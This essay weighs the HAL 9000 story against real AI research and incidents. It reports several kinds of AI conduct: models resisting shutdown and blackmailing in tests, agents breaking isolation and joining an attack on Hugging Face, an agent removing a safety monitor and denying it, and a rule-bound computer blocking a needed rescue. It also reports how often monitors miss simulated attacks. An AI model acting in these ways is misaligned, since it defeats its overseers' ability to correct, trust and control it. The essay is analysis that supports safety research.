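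Perez cites a later benchmark, from January 2026, that tested models in realistic, harmless situations. The models misbehaved in about 16% of the cases that tested resistance to shutdown, compared with 26% of those that tested whether they would cut corners to save effort. These tests are too different from the blackmail tests for the figures to show improvement. Perez also describes an agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) that was too willing to shut down. When a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

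A weakness of all these tests is that the models may realize they are being tested. Perez notes that models often suspect this, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility of a trick. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, or may play the villain if the script seems to call for one. This makes the alarming results of 2025 harder to interpret, as it would a perfect score today.

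### Could it succeed, and could people afford to stop it?

A language model's output is text, and Perez points out that this text does nothing until another program acts on it. When a user asks a model to send an email, the model writes a request, and the program that holds the email account sends it. People can therefore stop the system by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. HAL controls the ship without such a program in between, so the airlock motors start when he decides to open it.

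This is probably the best argument for the switch-off objection, but it assumes that the surrounding programs are secure. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were in an internal test of their hacking abilities, with some safeguards reduced. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and got onto the internet, where 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was being scored, so the motive again seems to have been the task rather than survival. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, so until then nobody knew which system to switch off.

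OpenAI has since changed its procedures so that an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to Axios, OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But monitors miss things. When Anthropic tested one of its own on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

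Whether a system can be switched off also depends on where it runs. HAL is one computer on one ship, whereas Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many machines, with no single plug to pull. If one company controls all the machines, it may still be able to shut the system down. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. But if anyone can download a model, no company can recall the copies.

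The models did nothing to prevent their withdrawal, but the people involved argued about whether it was justified. The government pointed to a method of getting around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Customers did not regain full access until July 1. That disruption was tolerable for a product three days old, but it would be much worse for a system that had spent years running a power grid or a hospital.

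Perez had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, what was missing was mostly the legal authority to order one in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents.

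## Where does the comparison with HAL fail, and what does it get right?

Kubrick and Clarke could have had HAL open the doors. The film would have been less dramatic, but nothing about computers prevented it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that writers' freedom to choose what happens is a reason not to start a discussion of AI from a film at all. He complains that more than half the time, people respond to the subject by naming a film or a famous fictional robot.

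### The authors chose the outcome

A novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to many outcomes or admit to not knowing. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an absurd hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Authors also pick what people will enjoy watching. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning, though this may be much more likely than a battle that human heroes win. A film in which HAL misjudged the antenna, accepted the correction and flew on to Jupiter would also have been less entertaining.

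Every added detail also makes a story less probable. Suppose HAL's story has ten independent features, such as a single computer running the ship, a secret kept from the crew and a false fault report, each with an even chance of coming true. The chance of all ten together is 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky estimates that the details of *The Matrix* halve its probability about a hundred times. Viewers don't notice this improbability because they remember all the details under one short name.

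An illustration doesn't have to be probable, though. The argument about the robot that fetches coffee works for a reader who has never seen *2001*, because it only compares what happens if the robot keeps running with what happens if it stops. HAL makes it easier to picture. Anyone who quotes the line can check whether their argument still works without HAL. The argument that an AI would fight disconnection because HAL did doesn't, since HAL is its only evidence.

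Yudkowsky's complaint about framing is harder to answer. Journalists ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child. They aren't claiming that it will be like *2001*, but their question leaves out every other possibility. Even when a careful writer uses HAL as an example, readers picture one machine with one voice, controlling the door of one ship, and are less likely to think of a program running in a thousand copies.

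### Does HAL have to be afraid?

Thierry (2018), in *AI like HAL 9000 can never exist because real emotions aren’t programmable*, objects to a different part of the story, HAL's emotions. He points to the scene in the memory chamber where HAL says he is afraid, and thinks that HAL's emotions make him one of the most human-like machines in fiction. If real emotions can't be programmed, as he argues, nobody will ever build a machine like HAL.

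The film leaves open whether HAL has feelings. When a television interviewer asks, Bowman answers that HAL acts as if he had genuine emotions because his makers programmed him that way to make him easier to talk to, but that he doesn't think anyone can truthfully say whether the feelings are real. "Programmed" is a poor description of how today's language models come to sound emotional. Developers don't write a model's replies line by line. They train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it by or about frightened people, so it can produce the words of fear whether or not it feels anything.

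Kubrick's explanation that HAL had a nervous breakdown makes little sense if HAL has no emotions. The same is true of quoting the memory chamber scene to suggest that shutting down a machine could be cruel. But most uses of the line don't depend on emotion. When HAL refuses to open the pod bay doors, he talks about the mission and the plan to disconnect him, and mentions no feelings apart from the polite "I'm sorry" and "I'm afraid". A chatbot can decline a request, and a robot can avoid its off switch, without feeling anything. Even Dennett's murder charge doesn't require HAL to have emotions.

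Brookings says that whether a machine is conscious is an academic question if the results are the same, though it grants that some researchers expect self-aware machines to deceive and plan in ways that other machines can't. That distinction looks doubtful because one of OpenAI's agents has removed a safety monitor and denied doing so, and OpenAI could establish the deception without first deciding whether the agent was conscious.

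### Obedience or rebellion?

Brookings also thinks most people draw the wrong lesson from HAL. It contrasts him with Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, which attacks people to preserve itself. HAL kills to preserve his mission, so Brookings sees him as a warning about machines that obey too well. Such a machine follows its instructions literally, like a genie granting a wish. Brookings' real-world examples include the trading programs that set off a sudden market crash and YouTube's recommendations, which it says promoted misinformation because that kept people watching.

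In *Forget Skynet*, an article for the entertainment site Den of Geek, Rojas (2026) also prefers HAL as a warning, but for a different reason. A passenger who tells a car to get to the airport as fast as possible leaves a lot unsaid, including that it shouldn't run anyone over. HAL's instructions, by contrast, are clear enough but conflict with each other. Rojas quotes an early screenplay in which Mission Control blames an "incompatible conflict" between HAL's truth programming and his instructions to lie. Kubrick left that explanation out of the finished film.

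As Rojas tells it, Skynet attacked after frightened people tried to shut it down. In chapter 27 of the novel, Clarke has HAL turn on the crew for much the same reason, so the contrast with Skynet does not hold there. HAL isn't especially obedient, either. Dr. Simonson was giving the order to disconnect him when the antenna failed, and an overly obedient machine would have let the crew carry out the order.

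Brookings could answer that HAL disobeys people for the sake of the goal they gave him. But in the novel, he resists even after Mission Control's assurance that it could run the ship from Earth. If he cared only about the mission, he would have had much less reason to resist. Clarke also has HAL decide to protect himself first, and then to continue the mission alone. Brookings' reading is easier to defend in the film, where nobody gives HAL such an assurance.

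Real cases can be just as hard to classify. Rojas cites OpenAI's finding that persistence was one cause of the July attack on Hugging Face. When agents faced test tasks they apparently couldn't solve, some gave up, while others reasoned more and tried increasingly risky methods. These persistent agents broke the rules of the test to do the job they had been given, so neither "obedient" nor "rebellious" describes them well.

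### The computer that refused to kill

Disobedience alone can't be what makes HAL dangerous, because the computer in the earliest draft of the story disobeys an order and harms no one. That computer is a roughly humanoid robot called Socrates, which oversees research into long hibernation. To impress a visiting senator, its designer orders it to turn off the oxygen to two sleeping subjects. Socrates refuses, citing Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. In the finished film, HAL kills three hibernating crew members by shutting off their life support, and nobody has ordered him to.

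A later draft has a less admirable refusal. The antenna has torn loose, and Bowman wants to go after it in a pod. The computer, now called Athena, won't let him leave because "Directive 15" forbids leaving the ship unattended. The rule would be sensible on an ordinary day, but here Bowman has to modify the computer's program while the antenna drifts away.

In 2015, Briggs and Scheutz argued in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* that robots will need ways to decide when to reject an order and how best to do it, and they demonstrated a mechanism that rejects orders and explains why. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* pointed out that their robot ignored orders that would lead it to harm itself, which reverses Asimov's ranking of obedience above self-protection. This sounds uncomfortably like HAL, but a person who hears the robot's reason can correct a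 mistake in it or find another way to do the job.

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later concluded that robots must be able to reject orders that could harm people. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* opens with HAL's line, but argues that disobedient machines are less of a worry than devious owners and misunderstood commands.

HAL would presumably say that his refusal was justified too, so having a reason isn't enough to justify a machine's refusal. HAL's refusal leaves a man outside to die and stops the people responsible for HAL from correcting him. Socrates' refusal keeps two people alive and doesn't prevent the designer from switching Socrates off afterward.

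### One computer for every door

An engineer might blame the ship's design more than HAL's character. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) recommend studying the properties of the whole system around an accident instead of looking for a single root cause. They draw on Charles Perrow, who argued in his 1984 theory of "normal accidents" that accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others.

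Discovery is an extreme case because one computer, HAL, diagnoses and reports faults, points the antenna through which Earth checks his work, moves the pods, runs the airlocks and keeps the sleepers alive. An error in his judgment can affect all of these at once. In the novel, manual control of the hibernation units didn't protect the sleepers, because HAL still ran the airlock and could use it to kill them. In the film, Bowman survives because there is one airlock he can open by hand.

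HAL's fault report is also a design problem. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion. They argue that an AI that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than one that gives misleading information. HAL names a part and predicts when it will fail, but the part is not faulty, and Poole dies while reinstalling it.

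On this reading, much of the blame falls on the planners, who gave a machine built for accuracy an order to deceive and left it in charge of everything. Of the 92 cases in the database of AI incidents that Williams and Yampolskiy consulted, only eight involved some malicious intent, and the AI itself could be seen as malicious in only two. One of those was a computer opponent exploiting a bug in a video game. However, these were the weaker systems of 2021. Separate controls and independent fault checks would limit the damage whatever a machine's motives were, but they would not improve those motives.

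### HAL in the training data

Yudkowsky worried about how films affect people's judgment. Language models now learn from novels, scripts and reviews, so the story may also affect the systems people compare with HAL.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) looked for such effects. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its developers added a given passage to the training text. One of the outputs studied came from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. A person told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It replied that it enjoyed living and learning, and did not consent.

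The most influential passage found for a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was a scene from Clarke's sequel. HAL is counting down to the engine burn that will let the crew escape without him. He tells Dr. Chandra that he enjoys working with human beings and is sorry they can't stay, while a crewman keeps one hand near a cutoff switch. The passage shows HAL's reluctance but ends while he is silent, before he accepts his destruction so that the others can get away.

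Another passage in the top ten is about a household assistant called Joe, who won't unlock the front door because his owner wants a takeaway and says, "I'm sorry, Sam. I can't let you do that." The list also includes a passage about a man facing a snake in the desert, a legal argument about bodily consent and a chatbot's stock denials that it feels fear. For a much smaller model, the top passages only shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", which appeared in an article about Israeli coalition politics.

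Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the assistant's sentences in the training text. They concluded that the larger model was imitating such characters' behavior at a fairly abstract level. Their results don't show that HAL caused the reply. The influence was spread over many passages, they could search only a fraction of the text, and they analyzed the model as it was before its training as an assistant. The method also estimates only small changes to a finished model, so they can't use it to determine how the assistant would have answered if Clarke had never written the book. Fiction was not the only influence. When the assistant claimed in another reply that it wanted resources and survival, the most influential passages were almost all articles about AI risk, including one that explained why a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its off switch.

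Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different texts. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly or well. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The added documents covered situations like those in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

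| Training text | Bad choices, situations like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI helped, but the filter took out about 9% of the text, much of it nonfiction, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to stories, let alone to HAL. Adding good examples helped far more. Adding bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over to other situations. Once every model had received the same further training as a chatbot, the one given extra bad examples chose badly less often than the ordinary one.

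Anthropic has tried good examples on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude had blackmailed an executive in the company's shutdown tests. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on its expectations of how an AI would act in one, which it "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, which fits this explanation.

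They then trained older Claude models on new stories in which AIs behave admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter. A remedy can work without revealing the cause, so these results are better evidence that good stories help than that stories about HAL and similar AIs caused the misbehavior.

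Shutdown resistance can also come from training data that looks ordinary. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small sets of such data that change a model's behavior in some unrelated way. The search found 6,575 sets for eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers read a sample of 64 sets and tried to name a behavior each one produced. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. About two thirds of the 64 sets produced shutdown resistance, though only eight were designed to.

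Ye and colleagues believe that last result arose because the extra training made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often met with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the training. They ran the search on a very small model, although most of the sets also worked on five others. They tested single replies rather than actions. Even so, a few pages of ordinary-looking questions and answers can make a small model talk more like HAL.
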